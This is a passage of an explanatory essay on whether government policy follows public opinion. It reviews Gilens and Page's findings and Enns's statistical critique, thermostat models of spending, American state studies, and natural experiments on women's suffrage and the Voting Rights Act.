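Gilens objected that the policies at the top and bottom of the list would differ if middle-income Americans were in charge, so different laws could produce similar overall results. He also thought there was too little coincidence for them to be satisfied with what their government did. In a rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that democracy by coincidence could be troubling and denied having claimed that the middle was consistently satisfied. By then they disagreed mostly about how much the groups'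 wishes differ.

*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) compared the side taken by the majority of each group. If 75 percent of the affluent and 60 percent of the middle favour a policy, their support differs by 15 points, but majorities of both groups want it. In Gilens's data, majorities of the middle and the affluent took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 policies, or about 10 percent. Bashir had found that the middle got its way on 47 percent of these disputed policies, and the 2017 paper also found that the affluent won only slightly more often. When it applied Gilens and Page's model to the disputed policies alone, the evidence that politicians responded more to the affluent than to the middle disappeared.

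These counts contradict Gilens and Page's statement that a majority of citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites. But they do not show that the middle and the affluent have equal influence, because most proposals fail, which favors whoever opposes change. If officials ignored both groups and passed a third of the disputed proposals at random, a group that opposed 60 percent of them would still win 53 percent of the time. The middle opposed change more often than the affluent in these disputes, so gridlock may explain part of its 47 percent win rate, and the affluent may have had more influence than their narrow lead suggests.

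The data also count some decisions several times. At least nine questions concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent. Because of such repeats, the 185 disputes provide less evidence than 185 separate decisions would.

### How Simpson's paradox can hide the influence of the poor

Enns's 2026 article is a more serious challenge because it questions the step that produced Gilens's most famous numbers, keeping only policies with a preference gap. Some of these policies were much more popular with the affluent than with the poor, and others were much more popular with the poor. Within each set, Enns found that policies with more support among the poor were more likely to pass, but the relationship vanished when he combined the sets.

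This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. An invented example shows how it can happen.

| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

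In the top two rows, policies with 20 points more support among the poor are 10 percentage points more likely to pass. The same is true in the bottom two rows. But if we ignore who likes the policy more, policies pass 40 percent of the time on average whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor support them, so the slope for the poor is zero.

The slope flattens because the policies least popular among the poor are mostly ones that the affluent like more, and those policies are more likely to pass at any given level of support among the poor. Keeping only policies with a preference gap makes the problem worse. If support for a policy is at least ten points higher among the affluent than among the poor, no more than 90 percent of the poor can support it. If support is at least ten points higher among the poor, at least 10 percent of them must support it. The two sets therefore cover different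 ranges of support among the poor, and the first set is larger in Gilens's data.

Combining the sets has the opposite effect on the affluent's slope, making it too steep. The policies most popular with the affluent are mostly ones they like more than the poor do, and in Gilens's data, such policies pass more often than others with the same level of support among the affluent.

Enns tested this explanation on 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups' opinions had the same averages and correlation as in the real data. He gave the poor and the affluent the same true slope, 0.164. He also made policies more likely to pass if the affluent liked them more than the poor did, as they are in the real data. Gilens's method then produced typical estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found.

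A government that responds equally to both groups could therefore produce Gilens's numbers. This assumes that the extra chance of passing for policies the affluent prefer does not count as a response to the affluent.

Enns's simpler correction fits a separate intercept, α, for each set of policies. The slopes in the real data then become 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. His other correction drops policies until both sets have the same distribution of support. It gives slopes of 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

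The results are less clear for the middle group, which represents the average citizen. Enns reports that using separate intercepts raises this group's slope from −0.01 to 0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the matching method raises it to 0.66. He has only 322 policies, too few to measure the slope precisely.

The strongest sign that the original method was flawed comes from applying it to other groups. Two earlier studies used Gilens's data to compare men and women. One found almost no link between women's preferences and policy, and the other found that policy moved against what women wanted. Women are more than half of Americans and vote at higher rates than men, so it would be odd for politicians to ignore or defy them for decades. With separate intercepts, women's slope is clearly positive in both datasets. The original method also made Democrats and independents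 look powerless, and the same correction reversed that result.

### Why the corrected slopes do not prove equal influence

The invented table also shows the main limit of Enns's correction. Three very different governments could have produced exactly the same four rows.

| Whom the government responds to | Chance of passing, in percent |
|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 10 + 0.25 × poor support + 0.25 × affluent support, plus 10 if the affluent like the policy more |
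| Only the affluent | 15 + 0.5 × affluent support |
| Only the poor | 5 + 0.5 × poor support, plus 20 if the affluent like the policy more |

The three governments in the example are impossible to tell apart because every preference gap is exactly 20 points. Real gaps vary, so real data could in principle separate them, but Enns found that in practice they do not. He simulated a government that responded only to the affluent, with a slope of 0.33. After his matching correction, the poor still appeared to have a slope of 0.31. When he simulated a government that responded only to the poor, the affluent appeared to have a slope of 0.31.

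The opinions of the poor and the affluent are too similar to separate the influence of each group. Even on policies where their preferences differ, support in the two groups correlates at 0.60. Gilens's method can therefore miss influence that the poor have, and Enns's corrections can show the poor having influence when they have none. Enns concludes that these data cannot show whether policy responds to any particular income group.

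### The 2014 model and its correction for survey error

Simpson's paradox does not explain Gilens and Page's result, because their model included all 1,779 policies. But without any correction for survey error, the model gives a slope of −0.93 for the middle and 1.66 for the affluent. Taken literally, this means that the more the middle wants a policy, the less likely it is to pass. Gilens and Page found this implausible and attributed it to errors that affect both groups' answers at once. For instance, if a question's wording nudges everyone towards yes, measured support rises in both groups, and their opinions look more alike than they are.

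To estimate the size of these shared errors, Gilens compared 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters had asked within the same year. He measured how closely the groups' answers moved together on the same version of a question and on different versions, and attributed the whole difference to shared error. For the middle and the affluent, he estimated that shared error made up 17 percent of their *covariance*, the extent to which their measured support rises and falls together.

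Enns argues that this estimate must be too high, because some of the difference comes from chance in whom the pollsters reached and some from real changes of opinion between surveys. The questions also differed. In one pair, one question asked about making privacy violations a crime and the other asked about laws that could put companies out of business for them, so a person could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

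The results depend heavily on the size of the correction. The table shows the 2014 model's results under different corrections.

| Correction | Slope for the middle | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.93 | 1.66 |
| Shared error only (as published) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Random error only | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Shared and random error | −10.02 | 11.14 |

The bottom two rows use Gilens's own estimates of random error, which is a separate problem from shared error. Correcting for random error alone reverses the published conclusion, so that the middle appears to have a great deal of influence and the affluent none, but this result is no more reliable than the published one. Correcting for both kinds of error gives absurd results.

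Enns also tried 3,744 smaller corrections for shared error in a related model with all three income groups. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle-income group had a significantly positive slope. In about another 44 percent, one of these groups had a significantly negative slope, a kind of result Gilens himself considers implausible. The slope for interest groups varied much less, staying between 0.45 and 0.55 in all three corrected versions of the 2014 model. Gilens and Page's finding that organised groups matter is therefore more secure than their finding that average citizens do not.

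### The public as a whole

Since the data cannot separate income groups, Enns compared the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions correlate little with public opinion. With all measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant.

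Policy follows public opinion even after accounting for the positions of major lobbies. This is good evidence that business groups alone don't decide what passes. It is weaker evidence of popular control, because the opinions of the public as a whole correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent. Policy would still tend to match public opinion even if officials cared only about the affluent. Politicians may also have shaped public opinion, which studies of how opinion changes over time can partly test.

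A few researchers have used other data to compare how well legislators represent rich and poor. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013) looked at 77 issues on which both California's legislators and its residents had voted. Enns reports that they did not find that legislators represented the poorest neighbourhoods less well than the wealthiest. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that US senators responded unequally to different income groups, but he could not rule out that members of the House of Representatives responded equally. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with much larger surveys and found no evidence that senators responded more to some income groups than to others.

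### The advantage that remains

Enns's corrections leave one of Gilens's patterns in place. If half of the poor support a policy, his estimates imply that its chance of passing is about 45 percent when the affluent support it more than the poor do, and about 20 percent when the affluent support it less.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on this, saying the pattern sounded close to what people generally took from Gilens and asking whether the political conclusions had changed so much. He suggested that most readers had understood "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a claim about relative influence. Enns answered that much of the press coverage had taken the finding of zero influence literally. The difference matters to voters because taking part in politics is pointless unless ordinary people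 have at least a little influence.

Enns also doubts that the remaining pattern benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The cut is among the policies with a better chance of passing because it had more support from the affluent than from the poor. But 83 percent of the affluent did not support it, so a better chance of passing hardly seems to benefit them. Enns adds that politicians lack detailed figures on the differences between income groups, and would have little reason to act on those differences instead of on total support.

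His doubt is reasonable, but it concerns who causes the pattern more than who gains from it. If half of the affluent support a policy, it has about a 38 percent chance of passing when the poor like it less than they do, and a 24 percent chance when the poor like it more. Politicians seem to have little reason to reject a policy because the poor like it, so something else is probably involved. Erikson suggested in 2015 that the policies the poor prefer face a more difficult political environment, which could include hostile lobbies, politicians' own opinions and the general difficulty of passing anything new. If so, the affluent may not have much influence themselves, but the poor would still be less likely to get policies that are more popular with them than with the affluent.

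The data also don't include the people who might have the most influence. An income at the 90th percentile was about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page used the affluent as a stand-in for the truly wealthy, citing a survey in which the opinions of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires.

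In reply, Enns cites a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 questions, their views correlated at 0.67 with those of the general public. If that figure holds nationally, and the affluent's opinions correlate at 0.94 with the middle's, then the opinions of the affluent and the super-rich can mathematically correlate at no more than about 0.88. The affluent would be closer to the middle than to the super-rich. Gilens's data therefore cannot show whether the super-rich dominate policy, and testing that requires evidence on donors and lobbyists.

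### Evidence from Europe

Researchers have taken Gilens's approach to Europe, where many countries have less economic inequality than the United States and private money plays a smaller part in election campaigns. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied decisions by the German parliament from 1980 to 2013 and found that policy followed the opinions of people with high incomes, but had no relationship, or even a negative one, with the opinions of the poor. If money in campaigns were the main cause of unequal responsiveness, we would expect responsiveness to be less unequal in Germany.

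The 2026 criticism applies to any part of the German work that relies on questions with a preference gap. Enns's results for American women show how Simpson's paradox can turn a positive slope into a negative one. But he did not reanalyse the German data, so the German government may really have responded only to people with higher incomes.

Enns directly criticises two other European studies, one of Spain by Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro (2023), and one of north-western Europe by Ruben Mathisen and colleagues (2023). They belong to a group of studies that use the preference gap as a variable instead of using it to choose policies. The simplest version of this approach is:

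**Policy = α + β × (Affluent − Poor) + error**

Multiplying out the brackets gives β × Affluent − β × Poor. In the model, therefore, support from the poor must hurt a policy exactly as much as support from the affluent helps it. With Gilens's data, the slope is 2.70 for the affluent and −2.70 for the poor, and the model could not have made both positive. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, the model produced a significant difference in 31 percent of trials, compared with the 5 percent we would expect from chance.

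Mathisen and colleagues avoid this trap by including the middle's support as well as the gap between the affluent and the middle, but this is the ordinary model with its terms rearranged. In Gilens's data, it gives a slope of 2.40 for the middle's support and 5.17 for the gap, which looks like evidence that politicians respond to both groups. To find the effect of the middle's support with the affluent's held constant, we subtract 5.17 from 2.40, which gives −2.77. This is the same implausible negative slope that Gilens had tried to correct. Rearranging the terms does no harm, but it cannot separate the effects of groups whose opinions are too similar. Enns did not test how similar the groups' opinions are in the countries that Mathisen and colleagues studied, so he has weakened the case for their conclusions without overturning them.

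Enns's criticism has least force against Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), which measures congruence, or how often policy matches what each income group wants, across many countries. It found that policy matched the wishes of the rich somewhat more often. This result does not depend on a slope that Simpson's paradox could flatten in the way Enns describes. But policy can match a group's wishes without the group having influenced it, and a group can also score higher simply because it more often prefers to leave the law as it is.

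## Tracking opinion and policy over time and between places

Rich and poor Americans want such similar things that a list of policies can hardly show which group politicians follow. It is easier to test whether policy follows the public as a whole, because opinion varies over time and between places. If people start asking for more defence spending, the government then spends more, and people stop asking, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

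### The thermostat model

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that voters respond to public spending much as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room. A thermostat only has to register that the room is too cold and switch the heating off once it is warm, without measuring how much gas the boiler burns. Similarly, few people could say how many billions their country should spend on health, but many have a view on whether it spends too little or too much.

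Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, set out the model in two equations, one for the public and one for the government. In words, they are:

**Demand for more = Ideal level − Actual level**

**Change in policy = ρ + γ × Last year's demand + δ × Party in power + error**

Demand is positive when people want more than they are getting and negative when they want cuts. In the government's equation, γ is how far policy moves for each unit of demand, so it measures responsiveness, as β does. δ is the difference that the governing party makes, and ρ is the change that would happen anyway. The equation uses last year's demand because governments make most of their budget decisions the year before they spend the money.

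Suppose a public wants spending of 100 until some event makes it want 110. Government A closes 40 percent of the gap between actual and desired spending each year (γ = 0.4) and has no other reason to change its spending. Government B responds just as strongly, but steady pressure, perhaps from a hostile lobby, cuts its spending by 2 every year (ρ = −2).

| Year | Ideal level | A's spending | Demand for more from A | B's spending | Demand for more from B |
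|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 95 | 15 |
| 2 | 110 | 104 | 6 | 99 | 11 |
| 3 | 110 | 106.4 | 3.6 | 101.4 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 110 | 107.8 | 2.2 | 102.8 | 7.2 |
| Eventually | 110 | 110 | 0 | 105 | 5 |

Both governments raise spending by the same amounts, and demand falls by the same amounts. But B always ends up 5 short of what people want, because with a gap that size public demand adds 2 to the budget each year (0.4 × 5) and the lobby takes 2 away. A researcher who studied only how the two governments reacted would find no difference between them.

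Surveys would not easily reveal B's shortfall either. Pollsters usually ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, and researchers subtract the "too much" answers from the "too little" answers to get *net support*. A score of zero doesn't mean that people have what they want, because answers depend on how the question is asked. In the 2026 essay *On Policy Responsiveness*, Wlezien points out that large majorities of Americans want to spend less on "welfare" and more on "the poor". People also ask for more spending when the question doesn't mention taxes or cuts elsewhere. Net support is therefore better for tracking changes in what people want than for measuring how far policy falls short of it.

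### Spending in the United States, Britain and Canada

Soroka and Wlezien applied the model to polls and budgets from the three countries, mostly from the late 1970s to about 2000. They could not observe the public's ideal level of spending, so they allowed for factors likely to change it. These were American dislike of the Soviet Union and later Russia for defence, and unemployment and inflation for domestic programmes.

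In the United States, net support for spending fell as spending rose in all six areas Soroka and Wlezien studied. An extra $10 billion for defence, about 3 percent, lowered net support for defence spending by about 2 points that year, and by more over time because some of each year's opinion carries over into the next. In Britain, an extra £1 billion for defence, about 4 percent, lowered it by 15 points. Canadians reacted clearly to the budgets for welfare and the environment but not to those for health or education, though they did react to social spending as a whole. Soroka and Wlezien had expected a weaker reaction in Canada because federal and provincial governments share many programmes there, which makes it hard to tell what either is doing.

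The next table covers the other half of the model, which is how much spending rose for each extra point of net support the year before. The amounts are in millions, adjusted for inflation. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual threshold.

| Area | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $472 | £29 | C$26* |
| Health | $553 | £36 | C$80 |
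| Education | $165 | £31* | C$29* |
| Welfare | $382 | – | C$348 |
| Environment | $116 | – | C$7* |
| Transport | – | £11* | −C$21* |
| Big cities | $47* | – | – |

In both the United States and Britain, a rise of about 20 points in net support for more defence spending increased that spending by 3 to 4 percent of the average defence budget. This response is modest for such a large change in opinion, but it recurs every year until the public no longer wants an increase.

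The American estimates depend partly on Soroka and Wlezien's decision to leave the national debt out of their equation. When they included it, the defence estimate fell from $472 million to $86 million, and neither it nor the education estimate could be distinguished from zero. The estimates for welfare, health and the environment held up. Soroka and Wlezien left debt out because it was closely tied to which party was in power and because it appeared to increase domestic spending, which made little sense. They also found a clear response on defence when they used the money Congress approved, which politicians control more directly, instead of the money agencies spent.

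Britain is the most instructive case because its public noticed changes in spending at least as well as the American public did, but its governments clearly responded to public opinion only on defence and health. Soroka and Wlezien attribute this limited response to the constitution. A British cabinet with a majority in parliament can pass more or less the budget it wants, whereas the US Congress can rewrite the president's budget and has moved presidents' defence requests closer to what the public wanted.

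Even when governments respond to public opinion, they may be responding only to its general direction. Support for different social programmes tends to rise and fall together, so Soroka and Wlezien separated this shared movement from changes in support for each programme. American spending on welfare and health seemed to follow opinion about each of those programmes, while spending on education and the environment followed only the shared movement. A rise in support for school spending alone would therefore have had little effect on the education budget.

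### Comparing more countries

Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, extended the test to 17 countries, using surveys from 1985 to 2008 that asked people whether they favoured cuts in government spending. They scored each country from −100, if everyone strongly favoured cuts, to 100, if everyone strongly opposed them. A 10-point higher score was associated with about 0.7 percentage points more spending growth the next year, or 0.4 points after they controlled for economic growth and debt.

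The result is fragile. The smaller estimate comes from 33 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Over the longer period from 1996 to 2006, initial opposition to cuts was unrelated to later growth in spending (a correlation of 0.04).

They found stronger evidence that federalism weakens the public's reaction to government spending. In countries with little federalism, an increase in public spending worth 1 percent of national income was associated with a fall of 2.3 points in net support. In highly federal countries the fall was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Voters in a federal country can be as interested in politics as voters elsewhere and still send their governments a weaker signal.

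Electoral systems may involve a trade-off between starting close to the average voter and keeping up as opinion shifts. Proportional representation usually produces coalitions, and some research finds that these start out closer to the average voter than single-party governments do, although later studies dispute this. But a coalition has to renegotiate whenever opinion shifts, and Wlezien and Soroka found some evidence that policy follows opinion less closely where there are more parties. Scudder and Grillos cite a study that found a closer match between European parliaments and public opinion where turnout was high. High turnout could improve representation, or people could be more willing to vote where they already feel represented.

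### The mood of the United States

In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson looked beyond budgets to American national policy as a whole. They combined many poll questions repeated over the years into a single measure of whether Americans wanted more or less from government, which Stimson calls the public *mood*. To measure policy, they counted the major laws Congress passed from the 1950s to the 1990s, adding the liberal ones and subtracting the conservative ones.

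When the public mood was more liberal, Congress passed more liberal laws. As those laws accumulated, the mood turned conservative again, much as a thermostat turns down the heat once a room is warm. Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson concluded that preferences translated into policy almost one for one.

The one-for-one estimate is a slope, the amount policy changes for a given change in mood, so it does not show near-perfect control. A point of mood and a major law have no common unit, so "one for one" depends on how the researchers scaled them. The estimate also rests on only about twenty Congresses. Finally, mood is measured along a single line from less government to more, so policy can move in the direction people asked for without giving them what they wanted. This happens, for example, if they want cheaper medicines and Congress passes a new environmental law.

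*Dynamic Representation* (1995), an earlier article by the same three political scientists, found that public opinion affected the two chambers of Congress differently. The Senate changed mainly because elections replaced senators, while members of the House changed course in office, apparently to avoid losing the next election. Voters therefore seem to control Congress both by choosing its members and by influencing those already in office.

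### American states since the 1930s

The fifty states offer many more cases to compare. They share a constitution and a party system but differ in opinion and policy. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, estimated how liberal each state's residents and policies were from 1936 to 2014. Their data covered about 300 issues, according to MIT News. States with more liberal residents went on to adopt more liberal policies, on economic issues and especially on social ones. The relationship grew stronger over time and was stronger outside the South.

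It was also slow. Policy moved only a little in any one year, and large changes took many years to build up. Suppose a state closes 5 percent of the remaining gap between policy and opinion each year. It would take 13 or 14 years to close half of the gap and about 45 years to close nine-tenths of it. Governments A and B, at 40 percent a year, got halfway in under two years. A state that adjusts at 5 percent a year is statistically responsive, but a voter who changes their mind at 50 may not live to see most of the resulting change in policy.

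Changes in the governing party accounted for only a fraction of policy's response to opinion. Caughey and Warshaw infer that much of the response came from politicians who adapted while in office. This seems to conflict with Matsusaka's referendum evidence, in which legislators mostly voted their own ideology. The two findings are compatible if voters often replace a politician with a more liberal or more conservative member of the same party, which would change policy without changing the party in power. Politicians could also adapt too gradually for it to show in a single vote, but enough to matter over decades.

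### How policy can follow opinion and still miss the majority

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips asked how often the majority gets its way. National polls interview too few people in a small state such as Wyoming to measure opinion there directly. Lax and Phillips therefore used national surveys to estimate what different kinds of people in each state thought, then weighted those estimates by how many such people lived there. This gave them estimates of support for 39 policies in all 50 states, including policies on abortion, policing, health care and education.

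Lax and Phillips found that a state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents supported it, even after they allowed for other influences. But policy matched what the majority wanted only 48 percent of the time, about as often as it would have by chance.

As with minimum wages, both findings can be true. Suppose that support for a policy is 52, 57, 62, 67 and 72 percent in five states, and a state adopts it only when support passes 65 percent. Only the two states with the most support have the policy, so policy follows opinion closely. Yet the majorities in the other three states don't get what they want. Deciding by coin toss would deny about as many majorities what they want, but it would not make adoption more likely where support is higher.

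The gap has other causes. Lax and Phillips found that policy was more polarised than the public, because states followed their general ideology and governing party more than opinion on the issue justified. A conservative state might therefore reject a liberal policy that most of its residents support, while a liberal state might adopt one that most of its residents oppose. Policy matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention. Some of the gap may also come from the polls, since people can easily support a proposal when the question doesn't mention what it would cost.

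One possible remedy is the citizen initiative, which lets people put a law on the ballot without waiting for the legislature. In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), Matsusaka compared ten high-profile policies across the states and found that they matched majority opinion 59 percent of the time. Matches were 18 to 19 percentage points more common in states with the initiative. But Caughey and Warshaw found that direct democracy made no apparent difference to how strongly state policy responded to opinion.

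This could be because initiatives remove a constant tilt against the public (α) without making policy more sensitive to changes in opinion (β). Minimum wages, which are closer to what residents want in states with direct democracy, fit this account. So do term limits for state legislators. Voters tend to like term limits, legislators have an obvious reason to oppose them, and almost every state that has them allows initiatives. But initiative states are concentrated in the West and differ from other states in many ways, so initiatives may not be the only cause. Matsusaka's ten issues were also prominent ones, on which campaigners are most likely to collect signatures.

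### Which issues get counted

All of these figures depend on which issues are counted, and pollsters usually choose the issues. The political scientist Alan Monroe compared national polls with what the government later did. Policy matched majority opinion on 63 percent of issues between 1960 and 1979, and on 55 percent of more than 500 issues between 1980 and 1993. The government may have become less responsive, or pollsters may have begun asking about different things.

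In *Democracy's Denominator*, Barabas (2016) compared studies that start from polls and then look for policy changes with studies that start from issues before Congress and then look for polls. The two approaches produced different results on responsiveness. Polls often had no question about the specific options legislators were considering, so Barabas warns that future changes in responsiveness could go unnoticed.

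Leaving issues out of polls could make the measured match between opinion and policy too high or too low. Suppose that Congress deals with 200 issues and pollsters ask about 50 of them. Policy matches the majority on 30 of the 50, so a researcher reports a match of 60 percent. The researcher cannot tell from these polls how often policy matches the majority on the rest. The true figure for all 200 issues would be 37.5 percent if policy matches on 45 of the other 150, and 67.5 percent if it matches on 105.

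Choosing issues from polls could make government look either more or less responsive than it is. Pollsters favour issues in the news, where politicians have most to fear from ignoring the public, and this would overstate responsiveness. But pollsters also ask about popular ideas that Congress never takes up, and each of these counts as a failure to respond. Starting from the legislative agenda leaves those ideas out, which could also overstate responsiveness. It also misses any issue that powerful people have kept off the agenda.

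Spending polls avoid some of this trouble. Pollsters have asked the same questions about the same programmes for decades, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in the list of questions. But the questions are very general, so they don't show what people think about a particular clause in a health bill.

### Wlezien and Bagg on what responsiveness is worth

The *Journal of Public Policy* published a forum on this research in April 2026. *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan, 2026) introduces Wlezien's essay as a contrast to the pessimism of much recent work, such as that of Achen and Bartels.

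Wlezien acknowledges that the connection between public opinion and policy can break at any of several points, and that failures are common. Even if voters have opinions and vote partly on them, politicians need to know what people want, have a reason to provide it and be able to do so. A law may also leave so much to officials that what they do is very different from what voters asked for. And voters may care less about policy than about results, such as economic growth, that governments only partly control.

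Given all this, Wlezien finds it surprising that policy responds to the public as much as it does. He accepts that it responds mainly on issues people care about, and mostly in a general way. But he thinks the evidence rules out the claim that elections fail to produce responsive government. Policy tends to change after opinion does. American voters also punish governing parties for going too far, which gives politicians a reason to pay attention.

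The political theorist Samuel Bagg replied that responsiveness can be real and still have little democratic value. He argues that people mostly take their political views from prominent members of the groups they identify with, and that the rich and powerful have outsized means of influencing which identities matter and what they stand for. If the rich and powerful also influence legislators, opinion and policy will move together, and opinion may even move first. Bagg objects to treating what people want as "whatever they happen to say in response to a survey".

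He rejects the idea that some enlightened group knows people's interests better than they do. He thinks elections are worth having, partly because politicians respond to voters on the few issues that capture wide attention. On the many other issues, organised interests have more room to influence policy.

Evidence over time can answer some of this. In most of the areas that Soroka and Wlezien studied, support for more spending fell after a government spent more. It would have held steady or risen if people simply came to approve of whatever their government did. The American public's mood also tends to turn against the party that holds the presidency, so governments seem unable to keep the public on their side. Some changes in opinion also have visible causes in the world. British support for defence spending rose and fell with the American public's hostility to the Soviet Union, which suggests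 that both publics were reacting to the same threat, although leaders in both countries influenced how threatening it looked.

But the thermostat model does not explain where the ideal level comes from, so it cannot be used to answer Bagg's main objection. Suppose that arms manufacturers pay for a campaign that persuades people to want defence spending of 110 instead of 100. Demand rises by 10, the government spends more, and demand falls. These are the figures in the column for Government A, and they would be the same whether an invasion or an advertising campaign had changed people's minds. The drop in demand shows that people noticed the extra spending, but it is no evidence that they came to want it independently.

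Wlezien answers that politicians have always tried to change what people want, as companies do. Nobody was planning to buy an iPhone before Apple made one, but people were free not to buy it. The comparison works best when there are real competitors, because a voter who hears the case for and against higher defence spending is in a reasonable position to choose. It works much less well in the situation that worries Bagg most, where one elite shapes the agenda of every party that could win.

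Researchers could make some progress by measuring the campaigns as well as the opinions, and by checking whether people who saw less of the campaigns changed their minds less. They would also have to separate two kinds of elite power that look the same in a graph of opinion and policy. If arms manufacturers can get contracts directly from ministers, and advertise only to keep the public content, public opinion has no influence on the defence budget. If they have to win over the public because ministers would otherwise refuse the contracts, opinion does affect policy, and a rival campaign that changed enough minds could stop the contracts.

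## Natural experiments: what changes when votes or voters change

The most direct way to test whether votes influence policy would be to give the vote to some people at random and not others, then see what governments did. Nobody could run that experiment, but a few historical cases come close. In a *natural experiment*, an event or rule changes one group's circumstances almost at random, which lets researchers isolate the effects of the change.

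Natural experiments avoid the problem of overlapping opinions in Gilens's data. If a reform gives votes to only one group, that group's power changes while everyone else's opinions stay roughly the same. If policy then moves in the group's favour, and doesn't move in places without the reform, the votes probably caused the change.

### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American women gained the vote at different times in different states. By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country, 29 of the 48 states had already given women at least some voting rights. Miller (2006), in *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, used the differences in timing to test whether women's votes saved children's lives.

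The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose child deaths fall by 15 percent in states that have just given women the vote, and by 5 percent over the same years in states that have not. The estimated effect of the vote is the difference, 10 percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that affected every state, such as a new medical discovery, and of any permanent difference between the states. Miller also allowed for a steady trend in each state, so only a sudden break from that trend when the law changed would count as an effect.

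Deaths between the ages of 1 and 19 fell by 8 to 15 percent once women could vote. Deaths from meningitis fell by 23 percent, from diphtheria by 24 percent, and from diarrhoea among children under two by 11 percent, although the evidence for diphtheria and diarrhoea is weaker. Washing hands and boiling water and milk helped to prevent these diseases, and health departments were then running large campaigns to teach parents these habits. Deaths of adults and of babies under one did not change.

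Miller's draft estimated that women's suffrage raised state and local spending on public health by about 20 percent. The published version (2008) estimated that it raised local health spending by about 35 percent. *Public Health, Poor Relief and Improving Urban Child Mortality Outcomes* (Fox 2012) supports the explanation that suffrage reduced child mortality by raising health spending. It uses data from 68 cities in the 1920s, where spending on health education lowered child mortality.

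Politicians responded to women's suffrage before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which provided more than $1 million a year for the health of mothers and children. Miller quotes a historian who says that politicians "feared that women voters would cast a bloc vote" against them if they refused to pass it.

The main doubt is that most states chose when to let women vote, and those becoming more concerned about children might have done so sooner. But Miller found no unusual change in child deaths just before the laws passed, and the effects were similar in states where the amendment imposed suffrage. The gaps in the records are harder to resolve. Only ten states had adequate death records in 1900, and not all 48 did until 1933. There were also no yearly population figures by age, so Miller had to use numbers of deaths instead of death rates.

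Women's votes also seem to have helped schools. In *Municipal Housekeeping*, Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. But white schools gained far more than Black schools, because Southern states still kept most Black residents, women included, from voting.

### The Voting Rights Act and state money

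Literacy tests were one of the main obstacles to voting for Black Southerners, and officials applied them much more strictly to Black applicants than to white ones. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests in the South. In the Southern states that had used them, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 33.8 percent in 1964 to 56.5 percent in 1968. In the other Southern states, it rose from 60 to 71.4 percent.

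In *Valuing the Vote* (2012, final version 2014), Cascio and Washington tested whether the new votes brought more state money. Ending literacy tests should have mattered most in counties with many Black residents, so they compared how state funding grew in counties with larger and smaller Black populations. But funding might have shifted towards counties with larger Black populations anyway, for instance because of school desegregation. They therefore made the same comparison in Southern states that had not used the tests, and subtracted that result from the first. The table shows the calculation with invented figures.

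| Growth in state funding per person | County that is 40% Black | County that is 20% Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had literacy tests | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| States that did not | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

In this example, which uses invented figures that match the size of the real effect, ending the tests added 10 points to funding growth in the county with more Black residents. For each additional ten percentage points in the Black share of a county's population, ending the tests raised state funding per person by about 5 percent over the next decade and a half. The average county in a state that had used the tests gained 12.4 percent. This was substantial because local governments in the South had been getting nearly 40 percent of their revenue from their states. Almost three-quarters of that money was for education.

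White politicians made most of these decisions. The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black state legislators. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, courted Black voters in the 1970s. In this case, at least, politicians seem to have adapted to a new electorate without being replaced.

Cascio and Washington acknowledge that county-level data cannot show who within a county benefited. A county with many Black residents could have spent the extra money on its white schools. But the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same areas, which suggests that at least some of the money reached them.

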